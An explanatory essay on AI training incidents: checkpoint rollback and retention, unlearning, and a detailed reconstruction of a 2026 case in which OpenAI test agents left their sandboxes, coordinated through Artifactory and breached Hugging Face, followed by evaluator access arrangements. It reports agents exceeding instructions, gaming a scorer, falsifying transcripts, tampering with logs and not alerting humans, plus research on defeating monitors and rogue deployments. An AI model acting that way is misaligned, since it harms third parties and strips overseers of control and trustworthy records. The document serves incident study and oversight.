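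OpenAI could roll back the update before diagnosing the problem because the previous version still existed and people knew how it behaved. In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, a short first statement, the company said only that it had given too much weight to short-term feedback. Its longer account of 2 May still offered an "early assessment" that several changes, each of which had looked beneficial alone, had together probably weakened the main reward signal that kept flattery in check. One of the changes was a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings.

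The company has since said it will test for sycophancy before launches, block a launch over behavioural problems even when other measurements look good, and announce small updates too. It had not announced this update because it expected the change to be subtle.

The case was easy in that the fault showed within three days and the company had a good version available. The tests are more worrying, because a team that used them to choose a sound checkpoint could have picked the faulty update.

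### How often to save

A team can only return to a checkpoint that somebody saved. Saving too often wastes time on saving, and saving too rarely wastes time on repeating lost work. Engineers balance the two with a rule from work by Young (1974) and Daly (2006):

T ≈ √(2 × C × μ)

T is the time between checkpoints, C is the time to save one, and μ is the mean time between failures. The best T minimizes the total share of time lost to saving checkpoints and repeating work. Saving takes up a share C/T. A failure occurs on average halfway through an interval, destroying T/2 of work, so with one failure every μ, repeated work takes up a share T/(2μ). The sum is smallest when the two shares are equal, which gives T = √(2μC).

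*The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days of training on about 16,000 chips, or roughly one every three hours. If saving a checkpoint takes one minute, the interval between saves that minimizes lost time is √(2 × 1 × 180), or about 19 minutes.

| Time between saves | Lost to saving | Lost to repeated work | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 minutes | 20.0% | 1.4% | 21.4% |
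| 19 minutes | 5.3% | 5.3% | 10.5% |
| 60 minutes | 1.7% | 16.7% | 18.3% |

The rule assumes that the failure rate is constant and that the time between failures is much longer than the time it takes to save a checkpoint. *A Scalable and Extensible Checkpointing Scheme for Massively Parallel Simulations* (2017) recommends it only as a starting point for testing different intervals.

The rule also does not reduce restart time, which matters more as clusters grow. Salpekar, Varma and colleagues (2026), in *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs*, put the failure rate on Meta's largest clusters at one every 18 minutes. A full restart takes about ten minutes, which leaves eight, or 44%, for training. They instead restart only the group of machines that contains the failed one while the others keep running, which raises the share of time spent training to 80%.

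### How long to keep what was saved

The calculation above also assumes that a failure is obvious when it happens, as a crash is. Some hardware faults corrupt the numbers and let the run continue. In a recurring job on about 32,000 chips, Salpekar and colleagues traced 37 interruptions from numerical faults to seven machines. Each investigation took between several hours and several days. In one case the damage was in 32 consecutive parameters out of two trillion. *The Ghost in the Datacenter* (2026) reports that a monitoring system at ByteDance counted 38,236 explicit failures and 5,948 implicit ones in three months. The system detected the implicit failures through sudden jumps in the training measurements, by which time the run was already going wrong.

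Aupy, Benoit and colleagues (2013), in *On the Combination of Silent Error Detection and Checkpointing*, proved that the best spacing between checkpoints stays the same even when faults take long to find. The detection delay wastes the same amount of time for every fault, however often the run saves. Their proof corrected an earlier analysis that had recommended wider gaps.

A training run can only be rolled back as far as its oldest saved checkpoint. If a company saves a checkpoint every T minutes and keeps only the latest k, a fault that happened more than about k × T minutes ago will be in all of them, and the run has to start again from the beginning. Ten checkpoints at 19-minute intervals reach back just over three hours. That is enough to recover from a crash, but not from a bad filter that goes unnoticed for longer.

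In the invented case, the last clean checkpoint of model A dates from day 2 at the latest. If the company deletes checkpoints after 14 days, that checkpoint was gone by day 16, while model B's starting point, from day 9, still exists on day 20. The company can therefore roll back model B but not model A, which contaminated it, unless somebody kept the original base model elsewhere.

Aupy and colleagues show how to estimate the risk. If detection delays follow an exponential distribution with an average of d days, the chance that a fault stays hidden for longer than L days is e^(−L/d). With an average of 20 days, a 14-day rule fails for about half of all faults. The company would have to keep checkpoints for 60 days to reduce that to 5%. Real delays may follow a different pattern, and a company that has found only a few such faults can hardly know the average delay.

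There is some evidence that delays can be much longer than 20 days. Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) discloses that a technical error gave the reward code access to the model's written reasoning in about 8% of Claude Mythos Preview's reinforcement-learning episodes. Developers try to avoid this because a model trained this way may learn to leave revealing thoughts out. The error had also affected Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, writes in *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* that the error went unnoticed for a long time and that Opus 4.6 had suffered an earlier, separate error of the same kind. OpenAI made similar mistakes and discovered them only when it built a detector and scanned its past training runs, according to Redwood Research's *A review of "Investigating the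 consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL"*.

Keeping every checkpoint for months would be wasteful. Saving one every 19 minutes produces about 1,360 checkpoints in 18 days. If the company keeps only one a day after the first 24 hours, it needs fewer than 100. Storage for weights alone is also fairly modest. *LLM360 K2* (2025) describes an open project that saved 360 checkpoints of a 65-billion-parameter model. At two bytes per parameter, these take up about 47 terabytes, though the extra data for resuming a run would multiply this several times.

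Age is probably the wrong criterion for deciding when to delete the most important checkpoints. A company could keep the starting point of each run for as long as it uses the resulting model or anything descended from it. Under that rule, an automatic cleanup job on day 16 would have found models A and B in the lineage graph and kept the file.

Aupy and colleagues also analyse a stricter arrangement, in which the system verifies its state just before saving. The last checkpoint in each cycle is then always correct, and no fault can destroy the whole run. This works if the check can detect the fault. A checksum can detect a corrupted file, but not a document that should have been left out of the dataset.

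### When the fault has spread

OpenAI has published an example of a harmless fault that persisted in later models. After it launched GPT-5.1 in November 2025, the word "goblin" appeared 175% more often in ChatGPT's answers. The company found the source only after GPT-5.4. *Where the goblins came from* (OpenAI, 2026) traces the fault to a reward that was meant to encourage a "Nerdy" personality and favoured metaphors about creatures. That personality accounted for 2.5% of responses but 66.7% of the uses of "goblin".

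During training, mentions of goblins also became more common in answers without the Nerdy instructions, by nearly the same proportion. Later models could also pick up the word from earlier models' outputs, and staff found many examples in the fine-tuning data for GPT-5.5. OpenAI gives no estimate of how much of the spread came from this reuse. It retired the personality, removed the reward and filtered mentions of the creatures out of its training data, but GPT-5.5 had started training before anyone knew the cause. For that model, the company added an instruction against mentioning goblins in Codex, its coding product. It also published a command that lets users remove the instruction.

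Model B in the invented case is in the same position as GPT-5.5. If the company only replaces model A, model B keeps what it learned from model A's outputs. The team has to remove those outputs from dataset 2, return to the checkpoint from day 9 and train again, losing 11 days' work. It should also mark all of model A's outputs as unfit for training, or they will end up in a third model's training data.

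Anthropic disclosed that it trained Mythos Preview partly on transcripts from earlier models, which had themselves been trained on transcripts from still earlier ones. Some of the oldest models had an incentive to keep harmful content out of their written reasoning. Producing a version of Mythos Preview without that influence would require going back several generations.

**Agent memory** is easier to overlook because it is separate from the weights. Many agents keep notes between sessions, such as a user's preferences or a procedure that worked last time. If an agent running on model A saved a bad procedure on day 7, an agent running on the restored model can read it on day 21 and follow it. *Always-On Agents* describes how a poisoned note can go unused until long after the session that produced it, and how a deleted record can survive in a summary made from it. Checking the current prompt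 does not help, since the problem is already in storage. The company needs to know which model wrote each note, and from which earlier notes. It can then set aside everything that model A wrote or summarised after day 5, including useful notes, until someone reviews it.

**Code** also stays in place after the company rolls back the model that wrote it. The evaluation script from day 12 will keep producing scores until somebody replaces it, and the company has to recalculate any score it used for a decision. People can read code and run tests on it, which they cannot usefully do with weights. Reviewers should not use model A to check the code, since it might repeat its own mistake. In its risk report, Anthropic also considers the possibility that a model deliberately puts back doors into code or poisons the training data of its successors. It judges the overall risk from Mythos Preview to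 be very low, though higher than for earlier models.

### Retraining, unlearning and quarantine

Retraining the model without the bad data is the only remedy that removes the data's influence by definition. For model A, this means repeating a three-day fine-tuning run, if the model it started from still exists. Retraining a base model takes far more compute. *UNLEARN Efficient Removal of Knowledge in Large Language Models* (2024) cites about 1.7 million GPU-hours for Llama 2 70B, a model from 2023, which is about a week on 10,000 chips.

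Machine unlearning is meant to avoid this expense. Engineers adjust the trained model so that it behaves as if it had never been trained on certain data but keeps its other abilities. Unlearning looks successful on the usual tests but not on tougher ones. Gupta, Surisetty and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Truly Forget?*, trained a small model on facts about 200 invented authors and then applied four unlearning methods to make it forget two of them. The methods did well on ordinary questions, with several scoring above 0.91 out of 1 for similarity to a model that had never been trained on those two authors.

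The researchers then had another model write trick questions, using role play, fake system instructions and half-finished sentences, and rewrite the ones that failed. Between 72.8% and 84.3% of the responses now leaked some of the unlearned information, compared with 87.5% without any unlearning. Asking the original questions in seven other languages recovered very little (2.95%), so not every kind of rewording exposed the information.

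These percentages are rough because they come from 40 questions and a model with three billion parameters. An automatic judge scored each answer for revealing the reference answer, and a score above 0.2 counted as a leak. People who checked ten responses by hand agreed with the judge on seven. Even so, the gap between the two kinds of test is too large to attribute to a lenient judge.

One possible reason is that current unlearning methods hide knowledge more than they remove it, much as ordinary safety training does. The survey *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026) reports this result from the most comprehensive attack on those methods. Small changes to the weights can reverse the effect of one common method. *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (2026) cites a 2024 evaluation in which brief further training brought back over 88% of the supposedly forgotten knowledge. Even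 without an attack, an AI company could bring back some of the old behaviour by accident, because it routinely fine-tunes its models.

Unlearning also suits the invented case badly because nobody can write a question whose answer would show that the loosened filter's influence has gone. The filter admitted many mediocre documents, which may have made model A slightly worse at many things. Gupta and colleagues, by contrast, knew exactly which facts the model should forget and could ask about them.

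Quarantine means taking the model and its outputs out of use without repairing them. It is quick and needs no diagnosis, but the company loses the use of the model, and the longer model A has been running, the more work stops with it. Quarantine is still the obvious choice on day 20, while the team finds out whether it can retrain. Unlearning could at most reduce the harm from a model that the company cannot yet do without, as OpenAI's instruction about goblins did for GPT-5.5.

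### What no rollback reaches

Rollback depends on the company controlling the copies. Once it has published a model's weights, it can delete the download page and ask people to install a corrected version, but anyone may keep the old one. Even people who install a version with some dangerous knowledge "unlearned" can restore that knowledge with a little fine-tuning, as *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* points out. A developer that intends to publish weights therefore does better to keep dangerous material out of the training data. Stolen weights are even harder to recall, because the company may not know who has them and a thief will not comply. A law that compels a developer to withdraw a model cannot recover copies that other people already hold.

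Published findings cannot be usefully withdrawn. A journal can retract a paper about a cheaper way to train models, but people who read it will still know the method. Similarly, staff who have seen an approach work know that it is worth trying again, even without the code, and take that knowledge to their next employer.

### Approval before the step

One objection is that reversibility is the wrong aim for research, because experiments are meant to teach people something, and people can't unlearn what a successful experiment taught them. On this view, a company that rehearses rollbacks gets better at recovering files, but recovering files doesn't undo the important consequences.

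The objection is right about findings, but it doesn't apply to most of the steps that lead to one. The company in the invented case could have easily undone the filtering and the fine-tuning up to day 5. After that, each day of internal use added outputs, notes and code that somebody would have to trace. If the company had published the weights, it could not have gotten them back. Asking what it would take to undo each step shows where a person should have to approve the work beforehand. A brief review might be enough before internal use, but a release would need a much more thorough one.

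Requiring approval works less well for dangerous knowledge. If the staff should not have learned a result at all, approval before publication comes too late, so somebody would have to decide before the experiment, without knowing what it will find. A company can do this for some topics, such as whether a model can help to design a pathogen, because the danger is clear from the question. It cannot do this for a discovery that nobody expected, because nobody would have thought to ask for approval beforehand.

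## Reconstructing an incident from its records

When something goes wrong that nobody foresaw, investigators have to work backwards from whatever records exist. They usually need to do the following, often returning to earlier steps as new evidence comes in:

1. **Preserve the records.** Copy logs, transcripts and storage before anyone repairs or wipes the affected machines.
2. **Fix a timeline.** Put events from different logs into one order and note how accurate each time is.
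3. **Identify the agents and their permissions.** Find out which agent took each action, with which credentials, and who set it to work.
4. **Test competing explanations.** Work out what the records should contain if each explanation is true, and look for it.
5. **List what the agents affected.** Include systems that belong to other people.
6. **State what the evidence cannot establish.**

The intrusion into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, is a good test of these steps because two detailed reports on it are public.

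### The intrusion

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing models on ExploitGym, a set of tasks in which an agent must exploit a particular flaw in a program to retrieve a hidden piece of data, called the flag. The agents worked in sandboxes, environments that were supposed to isolate them from the internet and from each other. They found they could leave each other messages in Artifactory, a service that supplied them with software packages, and some also used it to reach the internet. Between 11 and 13 July, agents broke into part of Hugging Face's infrastructure.

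Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July. According to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026), Hugging Face had reconstructed more than 17,000 recorded events and knew that an AI agent system was responsible, but not which model the system used. OpenAI linked the intrusion to one of its models on 20 July and announced this the next day.

OpenAI published its *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* on 26 August, the same day that METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) came out. Two METR staff and a researcher from Redwood Research had spent six days at OpenAI to prepare METR's report. They did not see OpenAI's report before publication, so METR's findings are not an endorsement of it.

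### Saving the evidence

The agents' activity crashed Artifactory on 4 July. The next day OpenAI took it offline, kept its storage, and then switched to a fresh copy. OpenAI told METR that the switch erased the messages on the agents' earlier board. Some record must have survived, because OpenAI's report dates the first message to 12 May. However, METR received only one transcript from before the switch.

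OpenAI copied the agents' new board on 20 July. By then, agents had gained administrator access to the machines running Artifactory, so they may have been able to alter the messages. METR found that agents had tried to edit or delete entries but saw no attempt succeed. It thinks significant changes are unlikely but cannot rule them out. Regular copies on a system the agents could not reach would have let investigators compare versions of the board to check for changes.

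Repairs can also destroy evidence. On 20 July, OpenAI's responders reinstalled the software on compromised machines and started to rebuild the whole cluster. Doing this quickly limits further damage, but it erases anything on those machines that nobody has copied.

### Working out the times

The transcripts METR received had approximate start and end times but no times for individual actions. OpenAI said it could not reconstruct the missing times with the time and computing power available. METR therefore looked for moments when an agent saw the current time, and estimated the times of the actions in between. If an agent saw 14:00 at action 100 and 14:10 at action 200, METR would estimate 14:05 for action 150. But if one slow command near the beginning had taken eight of those ten minutes, the true time would be about 14:09.

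METR tested the method by hiding about 139,000 known times and estimating them from their neighbours. The median error was about 12 seconds, 99.8% of the estimates were within five minutes, and the worst was off by about nine hours. The test makes the method look more accurate than it is, because known times tend to cluster. The method is accurate enough to show when hundreds of agents turned to Hugging Face, but not always to show which of two agents had an idea first.

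Even the dates of human actions can differ between accounts. OpenAI's report says that on 17 July the company first contacted Hugging Face about the intrusion, as a customer worried about its own data. *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026) dates this contact to 16 July.

### Matching messages to agents

Many of OpenAI's research jobs used the same Artifactory credential, so the account name did not show which agent had taken an action. The agents chose their own names on the board, but any agent could post under any name, and one impersonated another by accident. Some agents then began to sign their messages cryptographically. METR counted 429 signed messages among more than 70,000 messages and files, and the signed messages came from at least 19 agents.

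METR had to match the rest to the transcripts. For METR's first two visits, OpenAI provided about 285 transcripts, which it had found by searching for signs of the intrusion. METR took a random sample of 100 messages, identified 15 about Hugging Face, and could determine who wrote only three of them. OpenAI repeated the test with about 300 messages and concluded that the transcripts covered roughly 30% of the relevant activity. Searching for known signs of an attack is a reasonable start, but it misses agents that did something the searcher hadn't thought of.

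For the third visit, OpenAI searched for every ExploitGym agent that had used the main board during the period, which brought the total to about 1,300 transcripts. In a new sample of 100 messages, METR found the exact action that produced 93 and the probable author of another six. It concluded that its transcripts came from the agents responsible for well over 95% of the board's activity. Some transcripts had gaps, so the full set contained only slightly over 90% of that activity.

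About 1,200 agents had used the board, and about 700 had joined the attack. Around 95% of the attackers were copies of an internal research model that OpenAI did not intend to release, and the rest were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol.

OpenAI and Hugging Face had to compare their records to discover that they were investigating the same incident. On 20 July, OpenAI found Hugging Face credentials among files that its agents had stored in an outside account, and contacted the company. Hugging Face had already replaced two of the credentials. In its own investigation, it had also found the same outside account and the address of OpenAI's Artifactory service. Hugging Face had plenty of evidence about what the intruder did, but only OpenAI could connect that evidence to particular agents and their instructions.

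### Reading 70,000 messages

The copy of the board contained about 20 million files and directories. About 1.2 million began with the letters that agents used to mark messages, and most of these were fragments of larger files. After METR reassembled the fragments, it had about 6,000 files and 63,000 other messages. Many of the transcripts were millions of tokens long.

The three investigators could not read all this in six days, so they gave most of the work to agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, which cost about $400,000 in credits provided by OpenAI. The agents searched every transcript for twelve kinds of behaviour, such as tampering with records or trying to alert a human, and wrote more than a thousand pages of analysis. The investigators checked selected passages.

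METR reports several weaknesses in this approach. One analysis agent missed a large amount of data while preparing a chart, and another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. The analysis agents also tended to adopt the perspective of the agents they were studying. In one case, an agent under study had submitted a malicious code change under an innocent description, and the analysis did not make clear that this was deceptive.

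GPT-5.6 Sol had also taken part in the attack. METR did not catch the model lying in its analysis but is not confident that it would have noticed a lie. A second reading by a model from another developer would have been a useful check, although the two models could still make some of the same mistakes.

### Why the agents attacked Hugging Face

The first explanation was that the agents were looking for the answers to the test. Fortune (2026) reported in July that they had been looking for them in Hugging Face's datasets, and OpenAI's August report still describes them as trying to find solutions online. But METR concluded that they were mainly trying to learn how the automated scorer worked.

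Within hours of setting up the main board, agents had worked out how to produce the correct flag for any task. They did not just submit it, because they had read the ExploitGym paper and thought the scorer would check their transcripts for how they got it. METR understands that OpenAI had not set up this check, so the agents could apparently have received full marks without involving Hugging Face.

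METR had its analysis agents classify the reasons given by 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. Of these, 97 cited information about the scorer or access to it, and 89 cited solutions or records of other agents' attempts. The scorer was the main reason for about 60% of the agents, while solutions or other agents' records were the main reason for about 30%. METR did not have time to check these classifications carefully. The motives also overlap, because a record of an earlier attempt could contain both a solution and clues about the scorer.

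A model's written reasoning may not reveal why it acted, but here the agents' behaviour supports METR's explanation. Agents that already had the flags spent days looking for ways to make them appear legitimate. A stronger test would be to tell new agents that the scorer checks only the flag, then see whether they still look for information about the scorer. METR could not try this with the main model because OpenAI had restricted access to it after the incident.

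Impossible tasks also seem to have been a major factor. Of the 898 tasks, 198 (22%) had never been solved by any model, but OpenAI found that these made up 93% of the tasks discussed on the board. Agents often recognised that the attack was outside their instructions. One wrote, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." METR's search found only three to six agents that considered alerting a human, and none of them alerted one.

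### False entries in the transcripts

The agents' belief in a strict scorer gave them a reason to falsify their own transcripts. METR found at least 96 transcripts, about 7%, in which an agent had made a command or its output appear different from what happened. All of these falsifications were obvious, small-scale tests. METR did not learn that they had succeeded until its third visit, when it had the larger set of transcripts.

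OpenAI's report says that none of the manipulation attempts it observed affected the logs that its graders or monitors ultimately see. METR says the false outputs appear in the transcripts that OpenAI gave it. Both statements can be true only if the graders and monitors use records other than those transcripts, or if OpenAI did not count these tests.

METR's search could have missed subtler changes, since a successful forgery would leave little evidence. METR thinks it would probably have seen some intermediate attempts if agents had progressed that far. Comparing the transcripts with network records or Hugging Face's logs would be a further check.

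### What the agents reached

OpenAI reports that agents ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers, obtained production credentials and downloaded four private code repositories. The agents also proposed a change to Hugging Face's code, but nobody merged it.

On 16 July, Hugging Face reported in its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) that it had found no evidence of tampering with public models or datasets, but was still assessing whether the intrusion had affected customer or partner data. Schneier (2026) later reported in *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* that the agents had accessed five customer datasets, apparently connected with ExploitGym and a similar test. The only customer records they read were technical data about search queries.

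The agents also used another organisation's customer account and took over a customer's sandbox at the cloud provider Modal, but did not compromise Modal itself. On 19 July, agents gained extensive access to OpenAI's infrastructure, although OpenAI says this was not part of the attack on Hugging Face and did not affect its customers' data.

### What remained uncertain

METR could not explain why many of the agents stopped at about 01:30 on 12 July, in the middle of the attack. All eleven agents it had identified as the most important coordinators had stopped by early that day. METR suspects that some outside process ended their runs but did not examine the ends of the transcripts to confirm this. It is therefore unclear how much further the agents would have gone.

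OpenAI set the limits of METR's investigation, which did not cover how training had produced this behaviour, whether OpenAI's safeguards were effective, or the events of 19 July. OpenAI could also remove non-public information from the report. METR says nothing important to its conclusions was removed, except where the report notes otherwise. It also acknowledges that it made some drafting and redaction decisions partly to avoid discouraging companies from inviting investigators, though it stands by its findings.

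### How long discovery and disclosure took

The July intrusion followed two months of related activity inside OpenAI. The table separates the delay before discovery from the delay before anyone told the people affected or the public. It lists the Hugging Face intrusion twice because the two companies discovered different things at different times.

| Event | Act | Discovery | Detection delay | Notice | Disclosure delay |
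|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First message board | From 12 May | A team at OpenAI noticed it around 26 May | About 14 days | Public in August | Over two months |
| Agents gain control of Artifactory | 26 June | OpenAI, 5 July | 9 days | Artifactory's developer, 6 July | 1 day |
| Hugging Face intrusion | 11–13 July | Hugging Face, by 13 July | About 2 days at most | Public, 16 July | About 3 days |
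| Same intrusion, traced to OpenAI's agents | 11–13 July | OpenAI, 20 July | 9 days from the first access | Hugging Face, 20 July; public, 21 July | Same day; 1 day |
| Agents gain root access to an OpenAI machine | 19 July | OpenAI, 19 July | Hours | Public in August | Several weeks |

Missing records mostly made the investigation harder. Hugging Face had no record of who was running the agents, METR had to estimate the times of their actions, and the shared credential made it harder to tell agents apart. Better records would have sped up the investigation, but OpenAI already had enough information to notice trouble before the attack.

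Records that nobody read were a more serious problem. Agents wrote openly about the board and about cheating, but OpenAI had mainly monitored the reasoning of its internal coding agents, not that of agents in research tests. The company says its current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach. The claim is plausible, though OpenAI improved its searches after it knew what to look for.

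Other warnings reached people, but they did not act on them strongly enough. On 27 June, a monitoring tool detected unusual activity. Responders traced it to an ExploitGym run that was using Artifactory as a message board, but on-call staff advised that the run could continue. After the takeover came to light on 5 July, OpenAI blocked the known weaknesses and resumed its cyber tests two days later. The leaders responsible for incident response had not grasped the importance of the message board. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes these as warnings that the company missed or failed to act on, and OpenAI accepts that some could have led to an earlier response.

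Stopping the June run might not have prevented the attack, because the agents that broke into Hugging Face belonged to later runs. But if OpenAI had recognised the message board as a general problem, it might have kept the tests suspended while it worked out how agents were communicating.

**Late disclosure** mattered less in the July intrusion, since OpenAI told Hugging Face on the day it made the connection. But on 26 May, agents had used Hugging Face users' exposed credentials to write to the platform. Although OpenAI has found no evidence linking this to the July intrusion, a prompt investigation in May could have given it a reason to warn Hugging Face weeks earlier.

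The table can include only incidents that somebody eventually found. OpenAI found that agents wrote the first known file to Artifactory on 20 April, three weeks before the first message. It might never have looked for that file without the later attack. According to The Decoder, METR has documented dozens of other incidents across the major AI companies and wants companies to log such cases systematically, with independent researchers investigating the most serious ones or at least reviewing the investigations. Such a log would give a better idea of typical delays but would still understate them, because the incidents that take longest to find are the most likely to be missing.

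## Deciding who may see what

An incident log like the one METR wants would help outsiders only if companies let them see the records behind it. But a company has good reasons not to show everyone the same things. A description of how an agent got past a monitor helps the engineer repairing the monitor, but it would also help anyone trying to get past it again.

### Five levels of access

Suppose the company in the invented case announces after day 20 that it has withdrawn every model the faulty filter affected. Five groups might want to check this claim, and each could check a different part of it.

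| Level | What the company can show | What people at this level can check | What the company can withhold |
|---|---|---|---|
| The team | Its own logs, code, data and models | Whether model A has stopped running | Other teams' work |
| Internal audit | Logs, code and approvals from every team | Whether the lineage graph leads to other models, such as model B | Very little, perhaps only legal advice |
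| Outside evaluators | Reports, answers to questions, interviews and models; sometimes logs and code | Whether the company's list of models matches a sample of the records | Customer data and design secrets |
| Regulators | Whatever the law lets them demand | Whether the company broke a rule or misled them | Anything outside their powers |
| The public | Published reports, including those by evaluators | Whether the claim fits earlier statements and later events | Most of the evidence |

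Team A knows its own model best, but it may never have heard of model B and has an interest in the answer. Internal auditors can follow the graph across teams if they can open the records without asking team A. Outside evaluators are independent of the company's management, but they usually have less access. A regulator may be able to punish a false answer, while an evaluator can at most report publicly that it was false.

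The type of evidence matters as much as who sees it. A written report contains only what the company chose to claim, but a reader who can ask questions can follow up on gaps. Logs show what agents did, and code can show whether a monitor could have detected it. Access to a model lets evaluators test what it can do, and OpenAI has supported outside tests on early checkpoints since GPT-4. But Alex Mallen of Redwood Research said in NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) that it is very hard to ensure such results hold outside the settings tested. Testing a model also wouldn't reveal that its training data came from another model.

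An evaluator reviewing Anthropic's risk reports can see much more than the public. For a pilot review in 2025, METR received existing internal documents and written answers, and interviewed key employees. For its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, which covers the company's February 2026 report, METR had five passages that Anthropic had removed from the public version, a draft of an internal review, and answers to more than two dozen questions. In another review, METR (2026) read the unredacted report on Claude Opus 4.6 and assessed how much Anthropic had redacted and whether it had good reason to, which the public could not do without seeing the missing text.

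### METR's Frontier Risk Report

METR's first Frontier Risk Report, published in May 2026, extended this kind of review to four companies at once. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the models' written reasoning, and told it how they used agents internally. METR asked whether agents inside an AI company could intentionally cause harm. It divided the question into means (what agents could do), motive (why they might try) and opportunity (whether safeguards would stop them). It then wrote a private report for each company, and the companies approved which non-public evidence METR could disclose.

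To assess the agents' means, METR combined the companies' answers with results from six benchmarks and eight open-ended challenges, one of which was to hack METR's own infrastructure. According to METR's *Progress Report* (2026), agents could complete software projects that would take human experts days or weeks, provided progress was easy to verify. They were much weaker at strategic judgement, stealth and anticipating an opponent.

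To assess agents' motives, METR collected incidents from public reports, private disclosures by the companies and its own tests. It rated how far each agent had knowingly exceeded its instructions and what it had done to avoid detection. Agents facing hard tasks routinely deceived people or exceeded their limits to finish the task or appear to finish it. METR knew of no case outside artificial scenarios in which an agent had done something egregious to gain long-term power.

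METR found that companies' monitors had caught many instances of harmful behaviour but varied in quality. One of its researchers spent three weeks inside Anthropic playing the role of an AI model and trying to defeat the monitors. The researcher disabled or fooled them with modest effort and found several new vulnerabilities. However, the monitors would have caught the researcher almost immediately if they had also read the researcher's notes and brainstorming. METR concluded that current models would find it very hard to defeat the monitors in this way, because they need written reasoning for hard tasks.

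METR judged that agents plausibly had the ability and motive to start a small "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission. They could not have hidden a large one from an active investigation, or kept it running if the company made shutting it down a high priority. METR expected more robust rogue deployments to become substantially more plausible within months.

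METR says that its access let it state this limit on the risk without the caveats that earlier projects had needed. But it still depended on the companies to notice their own problems. They can't privately report incidents they haven't noticed, so the lack of worse incidents is weaker evidence than it seems. METR also relied on statements that the companies had not intentionally trained their models' reasoning to look legible. Such a statement could be true even if a company had trained on the reasoning by accident, as both Anthropic and OpenAI had done.

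The report was also a snapshot of February and March, before the first known signs of the trouble in Artifactory.

According to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026), METR said in October that evaluators of unreleased models should ideally have access to code and infrastructure comparable to that of an employee studying similar questions, including training code and the company's simulation tools. Evaluators with this access could run experiments themselves instead of relying on written answers.

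### Embedded evaluators

An embedded evaluator is an outside assessor who works inside an AI company with access to its staff, systems and records. On 12 September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to having them. Sam Altman of OpenAI promised to match this and spoke of "employee-like access". Ten days later, OpenAI published four areas for outside assessors to examine and seven principles for their work. One principle was that the company should have time to fix problems before assessors publish them (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*).

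Anthropic announced on 15 October that it had begun to give a METR team this kind of access. OpenAI named four assessors on 16 November: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Apollo has published some of its terms, which differ from METR's at Anthropic:

| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| **Team** | Six people, with office space and company hardware | Six people for four months |
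| **Access** | Internal systems, roughly as for Anthropic's own risk assessment teams | Selected models, checkpoints, training data, test results and monitoring systems |
| **Off limits** | Customer data, legally privileged information and model architecture | Anything OpenAI withholds for technical, security or intellectual-property reasons |
| **Publication** | No veto for Anthropic, which can require narrow redactions; METR can publicly question them | OpenAI can request redactions of confidential information, but not just because a finding is unfavourable |

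The details of METR's arrangement come from Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. In the Frontier Risk Report, METR used information about the architecture of each company's best model to conclude that none of these models could do long chains of reasoning without writing them out. If the arrangement excludes information about architecture, the embedded team may have to take a similar conclusion about the next model on trust.

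Apollo is looking for signs that OpenAI's models covertly work against their developers. It will assess four claims: that training did not encourage such behaviour, that strong tests do not bring it out, that models have not attempted it during internal use, and that monitors could detect the reasoning behind it. Assessing the third claim requires records of internal use, because testing a model cannot show what its copies have already done.

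Apollo can publish what OpenAI employees tell it only if OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently, according to the terms quoted in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026). Suppose an engineer mentions that a monitor was off for a week in August. If OpenAI won't confirm this, Apollo can say that OpenAI declined and explain how that limits its conclusions, but it needs other evidence, such as the monitor's logs, to publish the fact. The rule protects OpenAI against rumours and misunderstandings, but it also gives the company a lot of control over evidence from its own staff.

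The other three assessors have different jobs. METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run, setting its own priorities within the agreed access. It also intends to test OpenAI's monitors. Transluce will look for gaps in OpenAI's alignment tests, with access to models, documents and researchers that OpenAI has approved in advance. Goodfire will analyse the inner workings of models during training, mainly for OpenAI's researchers. Mowshowitz thinks this looks a lot like contract work, which seems right, although Goodfire will also publish some of what it learns.

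Sydney Von Arx, the founder of the AI safety group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four assessors seemed to be allowed to talk to employees and that none had access to OpenAI's Slack. In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), which carries the NPR report, OpenAI replied that no standards yet exist for embedded evaluations and that it expects to deepen these relationships. It added that assessors can ask to speak to employees who are not on the approved list. The assessors have more access than outsiders had before, but much less than employees have. Anthropic has come closer to giving the access it promised, at least to METR.

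### Money, publication and removal

**Who pays** matters because an evaluator that depends on a company's fees may not want to upset it. *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* (Koivula and Tlaie, 2025) gives the example of Arthur Andersen, which earned millions in consulting fees from Enron while auditing its accounts, and ignored signs of fraud. It also warns about assessors who own shares in an AI company or later take a job there. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) lists expertise and independence among an evaluator's qualifications, and rules out holding equity in the company. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* includes a protocol for disclosing conflicts of interest and cooling-off periods.

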